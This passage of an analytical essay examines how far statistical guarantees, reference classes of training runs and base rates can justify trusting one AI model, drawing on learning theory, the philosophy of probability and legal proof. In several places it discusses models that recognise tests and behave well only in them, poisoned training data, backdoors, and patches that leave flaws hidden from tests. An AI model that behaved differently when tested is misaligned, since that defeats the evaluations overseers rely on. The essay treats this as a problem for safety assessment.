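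Suppose 10,000 models are each tested on 3,000 demands. Unknown to the regulator, 9,900 of them fail on 2 demands in 1,000 and the other 100 never fail. Fewer than 2% of the 10,000 upper limits on the failure rate are wrong, which is within the 5% the guarantee allows. But suppose the regulator approves only models with no failures in testing, whose upper limit is 0.1%. All 100 perfect models pass, and so do about 24 of the others by luck. The limit is therefore wrong for about 20% of the approved models. If the proportions were reversed, with 9,900 perfect models and 100 flawed ones, the limit would be wrong for practically none of the approved models.

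The limit that a clean result gives is always right for the perfect models and always wrong for the others, so a clean result is not a relevant subset in Buehler's sense. Unless the regulator knows something about the population, it cannot tell whether 95% is too high or too low for the models it approves.

### Delta once the training data are known

The δ in a learning bound is a frequentist error rate, the kind Neyman defended. This is true even of PAC-Bayes bounds, despite their name. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) classes them as frequentist because they hold whether or not anyone believes the prior.

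Foong (2020), in *On the Interpretation of PAC-Bayes Generalisation Bounds*, asks what 1 − δ can mean to a developer who already has the dataset. The theorem treats the dataset as random, but for a known dataset and a fixed training method the inequality is simply true or false. To keep using the probability, the developer has to "forget" the data. Foong compares this to someone who knows that a number was drawn at random from 1 to 100 and is 95% confident that it is at most 95. A signal then comes on, which may reliably indicate a number above 95 or may be mostly noise. The person could stay 95% confident by ignoring the signal, but few people would accept that reasoning.

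A training set can contain such a signal. Suppose that 5% of a hospital's patients have a certain condition, and that a developer trains a diagnostic model on 60 patients chosen at random. If at least one of the 60 has the condition, the model learns to recognise it. Otherwise it misses every case. It makes no other mistakes. The chance that none of the 60 has the condition is 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%, so the developer can truthfully promise in advance that

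P(R(f) ≤ 1%) ≥ 95%

Now the developer reads the 60 records and finds nobody with the condition. The model's failure rate is therefore certainly 5%, and the promise is broken. If one patient had had the condition, the promise would certainly have been kept. As with the bubbles, the 95% is a correct average over the two situations but doesn't describe either one.

The developer can detect the problem only if they know from another source that the condition exists and how common it is. The effect shrinks with more data. A sample of a million examples has about a 5% chance of missing a kind of input that makes up 3 in a million. Missing it would hardly change the average failure rate, but the omission could matter to a safety case if those inputs were dangerous.

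Foong tentatively concludes that these bounds are no longer valid grounds for inference once the developer knows the dataset. That seems too strong, since the same argument would rule out the 95% limit from a held-out test as soon as someone had read the test inputs. Foong also makes a more moderate demand, which is easier to defend, that anyone who ignores information they know to be relevant should explain why it wouldn't change the conclusion much. For a learning bound, that would mean comparing the training data with whatever the developer knows about the inputs the model receives in use.

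The assumptions of learning theory are too weak to support a guarantee that is conditional on everything we have observed. *Conditionality principle under unconstrained randomness* (Vovk, 2024) describes n training examples, all with different inputs, in which the right answer always equals the input. If examples are independent draws from one distribution, a prediction that the next answer will also equal its input has a chance of error of at most 1/(n + 1), because under exchangeability an exception is no more likely to come last than in any other position. But if we treat the observed inputs as fixed, as Fisher recommended, each input could have its own unrelated rule for the answer, so we can say nothing about the answer for an input that has not occurred before.

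A workable compromise is to choose a few important categories in advance and give a separate guarantee for each. Vovk mentions Mondrian conformal prediction, which does this. The separate guarantees are less precise. If a developer divides 3,000 clean tests equally among 20 categories, the 95% limit for each category is about 2%, compared with 0.1% for all inputs together.

### Choosing which run to deploy

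The error rate changes if the developer chooses among several cases or methods after seeing the results. The rescuers could use either the interval between the bubbles or the Bayesian interval, each of which contains the hatch 50% of the time. If they always report the shorter one, they will be right only a third of the time. *Clever Methods of Overfitting* similarly warns researchers against calculating several measures of performance and reporting the most flattering one.

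Developers also select among training runs when they restart a run that goes badly, repair a model that fails a test, or keep the highest-scoring of several models. The frequency of faults among all runs may then be a poor estimate of the probability that the deployed model is faulty.

Suppose a developer trains ten models, each with an independent 10% chance of a hidden flaw, and deploys the one with the highest score. If every flawed model outscores every sound one, the deployed model is flawed whenever at least one of the ten is. The chance of that is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The flaw could raise scores this way if the flawed models had learned to recognise tests and to behave well only in them.

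If the flaw instead lowers the score below that of any sound model, the developer will deploy a flawed model only if all ten are flawed, which has a probability of 1 in 10 billion. For effects in between, we can calculate the risk by assuming that scores follow a bell curve apart from the flaw's effect.

| Effect of the flaw on the score | Chance that the top scorer is flawed |
|---|---|
| Always beats sound models | 65% |
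| Raises it by 2 standard deviations | 50% |
| Raises it by 1 standard deviation | 29% |
| None | 10% |
| Lowers it by 1 standard deviation | 2% |
| Always loses to sound models | 0.00000001% |

In every row, 10% of training runs produce a flawed model, so even perfectly accurate population data cannot alone determine the risk for a selected model. More runs make a harmful selection rule worse. With 20 runs, the 65% in the top row would rise to 88%.

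Testing the top-scoring model on fresh held-out data corrects for any luck in its earlier score, but the new test may miss a flaw that the earlier tests also missed.

Restarting and repairing can have very different effects. Suppose again that 10% of models are flawed, and that a safety test catches 80% of those and passes every sound model. If the developer discards each model that fails and trains another, only about 2% of deployed models will be flawed. If the developer instead patches each failing model until it passes, and the patch removes only the behaviour that the test detects, 10% of deployed models will still be flawed, even though all of them will have passed the test.

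If the developer chooses among trained models without repairing them, the number of runs limits the risk that the deployed model is flawed. Whatever rule the developer uses, the deployed model can be flawed only if at least one run produced a flawed model. If each run has probability p of doing so, the risk with n runs is therefore at most np. When p is 1 in 1,000, as in procedure C, choosing among ten runs raises the risk to no more than 1%. The limit is useless for ten runs if p is 10%, because it is then 100%. The count of runs has to be honest and include those that the developer abandoned or restarted.

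A better correction requires knowing how flaws and scores are related. The developer would have to keep the score of every run, the reason for each restart or repair, the rule for choosing the winner, and the weights of the discarded models. Suppose the developer takes a new test that detects a flaw earlier tests missed, and runs it on the saved models from 20 past batches of ten. The test finds the flaw in 20 of the 200 models, but in 13 of the 20 winners. For a flaw of this kind, the relevant frequency for a deployed model is 65%, not 10%.

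The developer can also use the new test on the current model, but the old models provide evidence about whether flaws that escape the tests of their time tend to produce high scores. If the developer had kept only the winners, it could not tell whether selection had made the flaw more common. If, for example, 20 of the 200 models had the flaw but only two of the winners did, that would suggest that selection had not made it more common.

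The developer could also avoid the problem by setting minimum requirements in advance and choosing at random among the runs that meet them. The deployed model would then be exchangeable with the other qualifying runs, so the frequency of flaws among them would apply to it. The developer would give up the highest score, but that loss is often small. In Jordan's experiment with image classifiers, most of the best seeds' advantage disappeared on new images.

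## Which class of training runs a model belongs to

If a developer chooses at random among the runs that pass its tests, the frequency of flaws among those runs applies to the deployed model. But the model also belongs to other groups, such as networks built on the same base model, networks from the same developer, and all language models. Flaws may be more common in some of these groups than in others. Philosophers call a group whose observed frequency is used as the probability for one of its members a reference class, and they call the difficulty of choosing one the reference class problem.

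### Rules for choosing a class

The Victorian logician John Venn pointed out that any individual has countless attributes and so belongs to countless classes. In one of his examples, 98 in 100 men aged 30 live another year, but only 90 in 100 residents of India and 20 in 100 men with cancer do. All three figures apply to a man of 30 who lives in India and has cancer.

Venn thought the problem mild when each class contains the next, because the narrower class usually fits the individual better. It is worse when the classes overlap but neither contains the other. Suppose that a stay in Madeira harms nine in ten English people but benefits nine in ten people with consumption (tuberculosis). These figures don't settle whether John Smith, a consumptive Englishman, should go, because both could be true whether consumptive English people nearly all die there or nearly all recover. A doctor would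 probably give more weight to Smith's disease than to his nationality, but that judgement comes from medical knowledge, not from the two frequencies.

Venn advised using a class that resembles the individual in as many ways as possible and still has enough members for a stable average. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach later turned this into a rule: use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. When two classes overlap and nobody has data on the cases in both, his only advice was to collect that data. His rule also does not specify how many cases are needed for statistics to be reliable.

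Some details narrow a class without making it more informative. In *United States v. Shonubi*, a New York court had to estimate how much heroin Shonubi, a Nigerian smuggler, had carried on seven earlier trips. Analysts used the amounts that 117 other Nigerian smugglers were carrying when officers caught them at the same airport. Shonubi also collected tolls on a bridge, but data on toll collectors would have been little help in estimating how much heroin he carried.

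Wesley Salmon, another philosopher of science, proposed a test for which details matter. Within a class A, a feature C is relevant to an outcome B if

P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A)

A class is homogeneous if no relevant feature divides it, and Salmon recommended the broadest homogeneous class that contains the individual. This class includes as many cases as possible without mixing cases that have different chances. Roth and Tolbert (2025) point out in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* that homogeneity must hold for every possible way of dividing the class, so nobody can verify it with a finite amount of data.

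The problem is often raised as an objection to frequentism, the view that probabilities are frequencies, but Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that it also affects the other main theories of probability. The classical theory counts equally possible cases, so the answer depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. On the propensity theory, a probability is the tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome, and someone has to decide which features belong to the set-up. Subjectivists, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, face the problem if they want those beliefs to match known frequencies. They can avoid it by allowing any consistent beliefs, but Hájek objects that their theory then doesn't explain why probabilities should guide our decisions.

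Hájek separates a metaphysical problem from an epistemological one. The metaphysical problem is that a single event seems to have several different probabilities. He dissolves it by making every probability conditional. "The probability that this model is flawed" then has no value until someone names a condition, and the probability of a flaw given the model's developer can differ from the probability given its base model without contradiction. The epistemological problem is deciding which of these probabilities to act on, and Hájek concedes that it is still unsolved.

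### Five classes for one network

Suppose a regulator is assessing a new model for a flaw that shows only after a year of use, and has records of older models that have been in use for at least that long. The figures below are invented. The last column gives the exact 95% upper limit for each class, calculated as for a held-out test.

| Reference class | Models | Flawed | Observed frequency | Upper limit |
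|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same procedure, new seed | 4 | 0 | 0% | 53% |
| Same base model, new post-training | 20 | 5 | 25% | 46% |
| Same developer | 60 | 6 | 10% | 19% |
| Same scale, any developer | 150 | 6 | 4% | 8% |
| All language models | 2,000 | 40 | 2% | 2.6% |

The observed frequency ranges from 0 to 25%, although every row correctly describes the new model. The class of 2,000 language models gives the most precise figure, but its members resemble the new model least, since many are much smaller and do different work. The class with the same procedure is the closest match, but its four models are too few to rule out a flaw that affects half of all runs.

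The classes also overlap only partly. Models from the same procedure have different base models, because a new seed means a new pretraining run, while models with the same base model may have had very different post-training. In the experiments on refusals, a shared pretraining run mattered more than shared data alone. That is a reason to prefer the second row for flaws that resemble failures to refuse, but it may not apply to other kinds of flaw.

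Reichenbach would tell the regulator to look for data on the overlap, here models with the same base model and the same post-training but a new post-training seed. A developer could produce these relatively cheaply, but each would have to be in use for a year before anyone knew whether it was flawed. If there were a quicker test for the flaw, the developer could use it on the new model directly.

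A frequency in a mixed class also depends on the mix. Five of the developer's six flawed models are among the 20 that share one base model, and only one of its other 40 models is flawed, or 2.5%. If the developer had built 60 models on this base, with the same share of flaws, its overall frequency would have been 16% instead of 10%, even if it had worked in the same way. The upper limits also assume that the models are independent draws from their class, but 20 models with one base model are not independent draws from the developer's output.

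A developer who can choose the class after seeing the results has an incentive to choose a flattering one. Venn noticed the same problem with insurance for visitors to Madeira. If insurers had one price for English people and another for people with consumption, every English person with consumption would ask for the cheaper one. The groups buying each policy would then no longer match the tables used to set the prices. A regulator can prevent developers from picking a flattering class by naming the class before anyone sees the results, though it may still choose a poor one.

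### Narrowing the class to one member

The regulator could describe the new model more exactly by adding its seed, the order of its data and the chips that trained it. With enough detail, the class contains only this model and any copies produced by repeating the run exactly. The frequency of flawed models in that class is either 0 or 1, and the regulator can find out which only by finding out whether this model is flawed.

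For the largest systems, even the class in the first row of the table may have only one actual member, since few developers would pay to train such a model several times by the same procedure. Statisticians usually handle unrepeated events by imagining repetitions. Fisher, for instance, treated observed data as a random sample from a hypothetical infinite population. Whether the imagined population is defined well enough to have a frequency depends on what varies within it.

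If only the seed varies, the population is well defined. A 32-bit seed has about 4.3 billion possible values, and if training is deterministic, each value leads to exactly one network. A fixed proportion of those networks is flawed, whether or not anyone has measured it. The developer may not have drawn its seed at random, since many programmers type 0 or 42, but there is rarely reason to think such a seed is better or worse than others.

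A population of datasets is harder to define. If a developer selects documents at random from a larger store, the population is the set of datasets it could have selected. But if it trains on everything it can collect from the web, there is no larger store to sample from. The distribution behind the data is then an assumption in a mathematical model, though it may still be a useful one.

Human decisions can make the population even less definite. Suppose engineers see the training loss rise suddenly, return to an earlier checkpoint and skip some of the data. With another seed, the rise might have come at a different time or not at all, and unless the engineers were following a written rule, there may be no fact about what they would have done. Such improvised decisions are not part of the training procedure, which is fixed in advance, so a claim about how often "the same procedure" produces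 flaws describes runs unlike the one that took place.

### The generality problem

Epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge, has a very similar problem. Process reliabilism is the theory that a belief is justified if and only if the process that produced it reliably leads to true beliefs. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, consider Smith, who looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple tree and believes there is one nearby. The belief is clearly justified. But the events in Smith's eyes and brain happened only once, and reliability is a tendency, so only a repeatable type of process can be reliable.

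Smith's process belongs to many types. Vision in general is fairly reliable, and judging that a tree is a maple from a typical view of its leaves is more reliable. But Smith also identified a tree behind a solid obstruction, the window, and processes of that type are usually unreliable. Reliabilists therefore have to say which type counts. Dutant and Olsson (2013), in *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?*, describe two ways of getting this wrong, which Feldman had identified in 1985. If the type is so narrow that it has only one instance, it is perfectly reliable if the belief is true and perfectly unreliable if the belief is false. If the type is too broad, it groups justified beliefs with unjustified ones. A class containing only one model has the first problem, and the class of all language models has the second.

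Conee and Feldman require a general principle for choosing the type, not a case-by-case choice made to get the desired verdict. They compare such choices to a theory that "the suitable type" of horse wins races, where the theorist decides what is suitable after seeing which horses won. The principle must also give plausible verdicts, and it must not use some other standard of good evidence and call it reliability. They examine three places where a reliabilist might look for such a principle.

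Common-sense types such as careful perception or a hasty glance are too numerous and too broad. A glance can justify the belief that there is a tree in the garden, but not a belief about how many leaves the tree has.

William Alston suggested that each process belongs to a natural kind that psychologists could identify. Conee and Feldman answer that psychologists describe the same process at several levels, as physicists describe one event both as water boiling at sea level and as a liquid boiling. Choosing the most specific description can make a nonsensical method count as reliable. Conee and Feldman imagine Jones, who counts the notches on a leaf, divides by six and concludes that the tree is an elm because nine is his magic number for elms. If only elm leaves have that many notches, his process is perfectly reliable under its most specific description. A network could similarly pass every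 test by relying on a feature that happens to accompany the right answers.

Mark Heller argued that the context in which someone calls a process reliable settles which type they mean. Conee and Feldman reply that speakers often have no type in mind, or have the wrong one. For example, an onlooker may think Smith identified a bird from a brief glimpse in poor light, when Smith actually recognised its song.

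James Beebe's later proposal uses Salmon's idea of homogeneity. Beebe keeps only types whose instances solve the same information-processing problem with the same algorithm and cognitive architecture. Of these, the relevant type is the broadest homogeneous one that fits the case. Dutant and Olsson prove that this proposal either fails to pick out a single type or makes the theory trivial by counting a process as reliable whenever its belief is true.

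Such a collapse can happen with training runs. In any class that contains both flawed and sound models, we could list the seeds that produced the flawed ones, and whether a model's seed is on that list would separate the two groups perfectly. If every feature counts, a class is therefore homogeneous only if its flaw frequency is 0 or 1. Salmon's rule has to limit which features count, for example to those that someone could know before the outcome.

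Other philosophers reply that the problem is not unique to reliabilism. Bishop argued in 2010 that it affects every plausible theory of justification. Anyone who defends a belief by citing the reliability of their method must also explain why that description of the method is the relevant one. Conee (2013), in *The specificity of the generality problem*, answers that process reliabilism has its own version of the problem. Juan Comesaña proposed that any account of what a belief is based on would also identify the right type of process, but Matheson (2015), in *Is there a well-founded solution to the generality problem?*, argues that this proposal fails and gives reliabilists new wrong verdicts. According to the overview of the debate at PhilArchive, an online philosophy archive, it is still undecided whether any of the replies succeeds.

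Bishop's argument applies to safety cases whether or not the theory of justification needs it. A developer who cites its record of sound models has to defend the class of training runs it used. An assessor who tests the finished network instead doesn't need that class, but must say which class of inputs the test represents.

A reliabilist has to judge every belief, but a regulator has to make only one decision, and sometimes the choice of class doesn't affect it. Dutant and Olsson note that, strictly speaking, a reliabilist needs only a set of types that are all reliable or all unreliable. In the invented table, a regulator who wants 95% confidence that the chance of a flaw is below 1% can refuse approval without choosing a class, because every class has an upper limit above 1%. A regulator who would accept a limit of 5% has to choose, because only the class of all language models meets that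 standard.

### Learning theory as an account of reliable induction

In their 2007 book *Reliable Reasoning*, the philosopher Gilbert Harman and the engineer Sanjeev Kulkarni treated statistical learning theory as a theory of reliable induction. Each theorem specifies its own process type, such as choosing a rule from a given class using a given amount of data, so it is clear what the theorem's probability refers to.

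A theorem still doesn't show which type is relevant for a given run. One run might count both as a choice among all networks with a certain architecture and as a choice among those with a short description, and the two classes give different upper limits on the model's risk. If the developer fixed both classes in advance and each limit holds in at least 97.5% of runs, both hold in at least 95%, so the developer can use the lower one. Observed frequencies can't be combined this way. If 40 of 2,000 models are flawed, the overall frequency is 2%, but all the models in some group of 20 could be flawed.

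### Reconciling two predictions

Buchholz argued in 2023 that deep neural networks can sometimes overcome the reference class problem. They can use many features of each case, which amounts to placing it in a narrow class, and learn from many cases, which makes the statistics reliable. They also often predict new cases well even after fitting their training data exactly. Roth and Tolbert disagree, because equally accurate networks often make different predictions about the same individual. Even if Buchholz is right about large datasets, a network trained to predict flaws from the details of training runs would have many features but few runs to learn from.

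Roth and Tolbert agree that data cannot determine one individual's probability, but they show that, with enough data, two models' predictions can't keep disagreeing for many individuals. Suppose two models predict each patient's chance of returning to hospital, and for some group the first model's predictions average 40% and the second's 20%. If 38% of the group return, the second model's predictions are 18 points too low on average, and the hospital can correct the model by raising its predictions for that group. Whatever percentage of the group returns, at least one model's average will be off by at least 10 points.

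In general, suppose that two models differ by more than ε on at least a share ε of individuals.

1. Divide those individuals into the ones for whom the first model predicts more and the ones for whom the second does. At least one of these groups contains a share ε/2 of all individuals.
2. In that group, the two average predictions differ by more than ε, so the observed frequency is more than ε/2 away from at least one of them.
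3. Shift the wrong model's predictions for the group by the size of its average error. This lowers its average squared error over all individuals by more than (ε/2) × (ε/2)², or ε³/8.
4. Repeat until the two models differ by more than ε on less than a share ε of individuals.

The process must end, because squared error can't fall below zero. Both models either become more accurate or stay the same, so neither side has a statistical reason to refuse the correction. The number of individuals required depends on ε and the desired confidence, but not on how complicated the models are. Ignoring constant factors, Roth and Tolbert estimate that about 34,000 individuals are needed for two fairly accurate models to agree to within 5 percentage points on 95% of individuals, with 95% confidence.

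### When the individuals are training runs

Suppose that the two models predict which training runs will produce a flaw. One bases its predictions on the record of the base model, and the other on the record for models of the same scale. For one group of runs, the first predicts a flaw in 25% and the second in 4%. The outcomes of 20 such runs would usually show which is wrong. If the true frequency is 25%, there is a 91% chance that at least three of the runs will produce a flaw, compared with about 4% if the true frequency is 4%.

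Measuring rarer flaws takes many more runs. Distinguishing a rate of 3% from 1% with roughly a 5% chance of error takes about 500 runs, and distinguishing 3 in 1,000 from 1 in 1,000 takes about 5,000. The general guarantee requires more runs because it covers any pair of models and any pattern of disagreement. Agreement to within 1 percentage point on 99% of runs would take about 9.5 million runs, by the same formula that gave the figure of 34,000. Jordan's 60,000 small image classifiers would be enough for the looser standard that requires 34,000, but nobody has a comparable collection of large language models.

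The runs would also have to be independent draws from one distribution, with known outcomes. Developers change their methods between large models, so a correction learned from last year's runs may not suit this year's. Even with enough data, the deployed model's run could be among the few on which the two predictions still differ. The predictions might also agree without being informative. If 2% of runs are flawed and both predictions are 2% for every run, they agree, but neither distinguishes flawed runs from sound ones.

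The method is more practical when the individuals in the class are inputs to one network instead of training runs. One team might predict that a deployed model answers 15% of legal questions wrongly, and another might predict 5%. They can collect 1,000 such questions, count the wrong answers and correct whichever prediction is further off.

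## Whether a base rate alone can justify trust in one case

Suppose a developer and a regulator agree on a reference class of training runs and know that 99.9% of them produced sound networks. If nobody has examined the new network, this base rate (the frequency in the class) implies a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is flawed, which may be low enough for its intended use. Courts, however, often refuse to decide a case on such a frequency, even when they would accept testimony that is no more reliable. Philosophers and legal scholars disagree about whether the courts are right, and their dispute bears on what a base rate can justify by itself.

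### Gatecrashers, buses and lottery tickets

To win a civil case in Britain or the United States, a claimant normally has to show that the claim is more likely than not. The philosopher Jonathan Cohen raised a puzzle about this standard in 1977. In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Statistical Evidence in Courts of Law*, Blome-Tillmann gives a version in which rodeo organisers count 1,000 people in the seats, of whom only 300 paid. They sue John, chosen at random, for gatecrashing. He is 70% likely to have done it, but it seems wrong to make him pay damages, and the same argument would succeed against each of the 300 who paid. If a police officer had seen John climb the fence, a court would readily find against him, although Blome-Tillmann estimates that the probability would again be about 70%.

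The legal scholar Laurence Tribe popularized a similar case about a blue bus in 1971. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) compares two versions of it. In one, a witness who is right 70% of the time says that a Blue Bus Company bus caused an accident. In the other, there is no witness, but the company owns 70% of the buses in the area. Courts usually accept the testimony but reject the market share as evidence.

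The puzzle also arises outside the law. Someone who holds one of a million lottery tickets doesn't know that it has lost before seeing the result, even though the chance that it won is only one in a million. Someone who checks the numbers in a newspaper does seem to know, even if the risk of a misprint makes them just as likely to be wrong.

### A causal connection

Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, suggests that market shares lack a causal connection to the accident. On her account, evidence is "individualised" if it meets this condition:

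*The disputed fact helped to cause the evidence, the evidence helped to cause the disputed fact, or the two have a common cause.*

A witness's testimony that a cab was red meets the condition if the cab looked red to the witness because it was red. Evidence that the Red Cab company threw a drunken party for its drivers that evening also meets it. So do some statistics. If the racial mix of a company's workforce differs greatly from that of the local population, a policy of discrimination could explain both the difference and the company's rejection of a particular applicant.

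Thomson thinks the connection matters because without it a correct verdict is a matter of luck. For example, Alfred believes that Bert will lose a lottery because Bert holds only 5 of the 100 tickets. If Bert does lose, Alfred is right by luck. Alice believes that Bertha will lose because the seller tore up Bertha's ticket stub before the draw, which guarantees that Bertha will lose.

In Blome-Tillmann's counterexample, Hannah is the first person to climb the fence at the rodeo, and hundreds of people see her and follow. The organisers later pick her at random and sue her on the evidence that 70% of the crowd didn't pay. Hannah's act helped cause that statistic, so the evidence meets Thomson's condition, but using it against her seems no fairer than using it against John.

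Thomson's condition may also exclude too much. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare include the question of what a court should do if Red Cab owns 100% of the cabs in town, or 99.9%. Thomson can accept the 100% figure, because when only one candidate fits what a witness saw, the sighting is evidence about that candidate. At 99.9% there is another candidate, so her condition excludes the figure as it would any other market share.

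### Sensitivity

Enoch and colleagues look instead at what the court would have done if the claim had been false. A finding is sensitive if it meets this condition:

*Had the claim been false, the court would probably not have accepted it.*

If another company's bus had caused the accident, a fairly reliable witness would probably not have named Blue Bus. But Blue Bus's market share would have been the same, so a court that relied on market share would still have found against Blue Bus.

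Blome-Tillmann offers a counterexample to this condition. Sarah is walking to the pub when she sees people climbing into a stadium and joins them. The evidence against her is a photograph of her inside and the fact that 70% of the crowd didn't pay. If she hadn't climbed in, she would have been at the pub and nobody would have sued her. The finding against her is therefore sensitive, although the evidence is as purely statistical as the evidence against John.

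The condition also fails when a convincing witness lies. If Blue Bus was not responsible, the finding against it cannot be sensitive, but the court has done nothing wrong if it had no reason to doubt the witness. Smith adds in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?* that a court often cannot tell whether its evidence is sensitive without first deciding whether the defendant did it. Enoch and colleagues claim only that sensitivity captures the difference in enough central cases, and Enoch and Spectre maintain in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law* (2019) that their account can handle the counterexamples.

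### Errors that call for an explanation

Smith proposes a condition that a court can check using only the evidence before it. Evidence gives a claim "normic support" if:

*The evidence being true and the claim false would need more explanation than both being true.*

If the witness to the bus accident was wrong, there must be some explanation, such as a lie, a hallucination or a misleading logo, whereas no special explanation is needed if the bus came from the other 30%.

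The hardest case for Smith is DNA evidence from a database search. In *Proof Paradoxes and Normic Support*, Di Bello discusses a Tennessee case in which only a DNA match linked the defendant to the crime. The chance that a random person would match was between 1 in 5 billion and 1 in 185 billion, and the appeal court upheld the conviction. Smith's condition would block it, because a coincidental match, however improbable, needs no special explanation. Di Bello argues that the condition would then also rule out fingerprints and eyewitness identification, since two people could happen to share a fingerprint pattern or look alike. In a reply, *More on Normic Support and the Criminal Standard of Proof*, Smith accepts the result for DNA matches with no supporting evidence but denies that it extends to fingerprints and eyewitness identification.

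Statistical evidence can also meet the condition. Blome-Tillmann, in *Statistical Evidence, Normalcy, and the Gatecrasher Paradox*, imagines Luis, a 22-year-old politics student, at a bullfight where 70% of the crowd didn't pay and anonymous protesters claimed responsibility. More than 80% of people his age, and of people with his kind of education, disapprove of bullfighting. If Luis did pay, we would want to know why he went, so the statistics give normic support to the claim that he gatecrashed. It still seems wrong to find against him on that basis.

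### A network cleared by its sister runs

Suppose a developer deploys an untested network only because 999 of 1,000 other runs of the same training procedure, with different seeds, were sound. Whether this evidence meets the three conditions depends on what caused the flaw.

If the flaw comes from an unlucky seed, the developer is in Alfred's position, because the evidence fails all three tests. If this network were flawed, the sister runs would have turned out the same and the developer would still have cleared it. A flaw also wouldn't need a special explanation, because the seed is picked at random, and even Blome-Tillmann, who rejects Smith's account, agrees that the result of a random pick never needs one. The networks' shared training procedure is a common cause, but it also produced the flawed sister, so it doesn't guarantee that this network is sound.

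The record would meet all three conditions if the flaw could instead come only from poisoned documents in the data that all the runs shared, and if such documents would affect almost every run. If the data had contained them, most of the sister runs would have been flawed and the developer would not have cleared the new network. Clean data would explain both the good record and the absence of the flaw in this network. We would need a special explanation if this network turned out to be poisoned when its sisters were not.

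A good record is therefore better evidence against faults that a procedure would produce in nearly every run than against faults that depend on chance. In the experiments on refusals, safety-trained models from separate pretraining runs on the same data often failed on different prompts, which shows that chance can matter a great deal.

### The case for relying on probability

Some scholars think that a high enough probability is all a court needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* describes cases like the blue bus as a key challenge to this view. *Statistical Evidence* (2022) argues that statistics alone should sometimes be enough for a conviction. *Causation, Statistical Evidence, and Toxic Torts* points out that courts already accept them in some cases about toxic substances. *Legal proof and statistical conjunctions* (2020) adds that when several kinds of statistical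 evidence point to the same defendant, it becomes hard to believe that a court must ignore them.

Enoch and colleagues themselves deny that the law should value knowledge above accuracy. They ask readers to choose between two legal systems for their children, one that convicts only on evidence that can support knowledge and one that convicts fewer innocent people. They argue that choosing the first would be a kind of fetishism.

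Enoch and colleagues defend courts' reluctance to convict on statistics alone by appealing to incentives. Suppose John is outside the stadium, deciding whether to buy a ticket. If 98% of the crowd are gatecrashers and courts convict on that figure, he will be convicted whether he pays or not, so the law gives him no reason to pay. They also leave open whether blaming someone requires knowledge. If the discomfort with statistical evidence is about incentives or blame, it gives no reason to doubt the probability itself.

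### Formulas, experts and broken legs

Evidence from psychology favours statistical prediction over expert judgement in individual cases. Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* compared experts' judgements about individuals with predictions from simple formulas, for outcomes such as success in training or return to prison. The formulas nearly always did as well or better. In 2000, Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 such comparisons and found the formulas about 10% more accurate on average. The experts were clearly better in only 6–16% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

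Meehl also described when to overrule a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but we learn that he has just broken his leg. We should ignore the formula, because it leaves out a fact that clearly matters more than those it includes. But Dawes, Faust and Meehl reported in 1989 that experts allowed to overrule a formula tend to find too many exceptions and worsen more predictions than they improve. Discovering a backdoor in a new network is therefore an excellent reason to depart from the base rate, but an engineer's feeling that the network is one of the good ones is a poor reason.

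Hart, Michie and Cooke argued in 2007 that we can learn almost nothing about an individual from group statistics. They studied two instruments that psychologists use to predict violence by sorting offenders into groups with known rates of reoffending. To get a margin of error for one person, they took a standard formula for the uncertainty in a group's rate and set the group's size to 1. They considered individual predictions virtually meaningless because the resulting intervals were so wide.

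Imrey and Dawid replied in 2015 that these arguments were seriously mistaken. The sample size in the formula is the number of people whose outcomes the researchers observed, so setting it to 1 discards nearly all the data. For a network from a class in which 0.1% of runs are flawed, the method gives a 95% interval of 0 to 79%. It gives practically the same interval if no run in the class was flawed, so the interval can't be measuring the risk from this network. If the regulator knows the rate in the class but nothing that distinguishes this network from the others, 0.1% is the right probability to use, even though the network itself is either flawed or sound.

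### Why a network is not a defendant

A regulator that wrongly rejects a network does it no injustice, unlike a court that wrongly convicts John, because nobody owes a network a verdict on its own conduct. The people with a claim on the regulator are those the network could harm and, to a lesser extent, those who would benefit from it. Enoch and colleagues note that people readily act on statistics when they take precautions, for instance by avoiding sandwiches from a deli with a bad record. A regulator can likewise refuse a network from a bad class as a precaution.

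Approving a network on statistics puts other people at risk, so the probability of a flaw has to be low enough for the harm at stake. Suppose the harm from a flawed network would be 10,000 times the good from a sound one. On average, deployment does more good than harm only if the chance of a flaw is below about 1 in 10,000, so a base rate of 1 in 1,000 is too high. If the harm were only 100 times the good, the same base rate would be low enough.

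Two of the legal arguments still apply to the developer. Thomson holds that when people will suffer a loss if we are wrong, we should not tell them we know something unless we are fairly sure we have a guarantee. The greater the possible loss, the surer we must be. Alfred may tell Bert that Bert has a 95% chance of losing, but he shouldn't say "I know you will lose" and advise him to throw away his tickets. Similarly, a developer that has only a base rate can tell users that 99.9% of such networks are sound, but it shouldn't say it knows this one is.

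The argument about incentives applies too. If regulators approve networks on the record of their class alone, a developer gains little by taking extra care over one training run or examining the resulting network, because neither will change the record much.

### Evidence from the network itself

A test or an internal examination can meet the conditions that a base rate does not. If a tester gives the network an input that would trigger the flaw and the network behaves well, its weights caused that result. If the network had the flaw, it would probably have failed the test. If it later turns out to have the flaw, someone will have to explain why the test did not detect it.

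This holds only for flaws that the test could have revealed. In Thomson's story, Mrs Smith sees a cab weave across the road but can't make out its colour. Her testimony is individualised evidence that the vehicle was a cab, but not that it was red, because the colour did not affect what she saw. Likewise, a clean result on ordinary inputs is evidence about how this network handles ordinary inputs, but not evidence against a hidden fault like procedure C's.

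In an internal examination, the examiner looks for the flaw in the network's weights or in the calculations between input and output, and so may find a backdoor without knowing its trigger. This method has the greatest advantage over a behavioural test if the network can recognise tests, but the examiner still has to know what a flaw would look like there.

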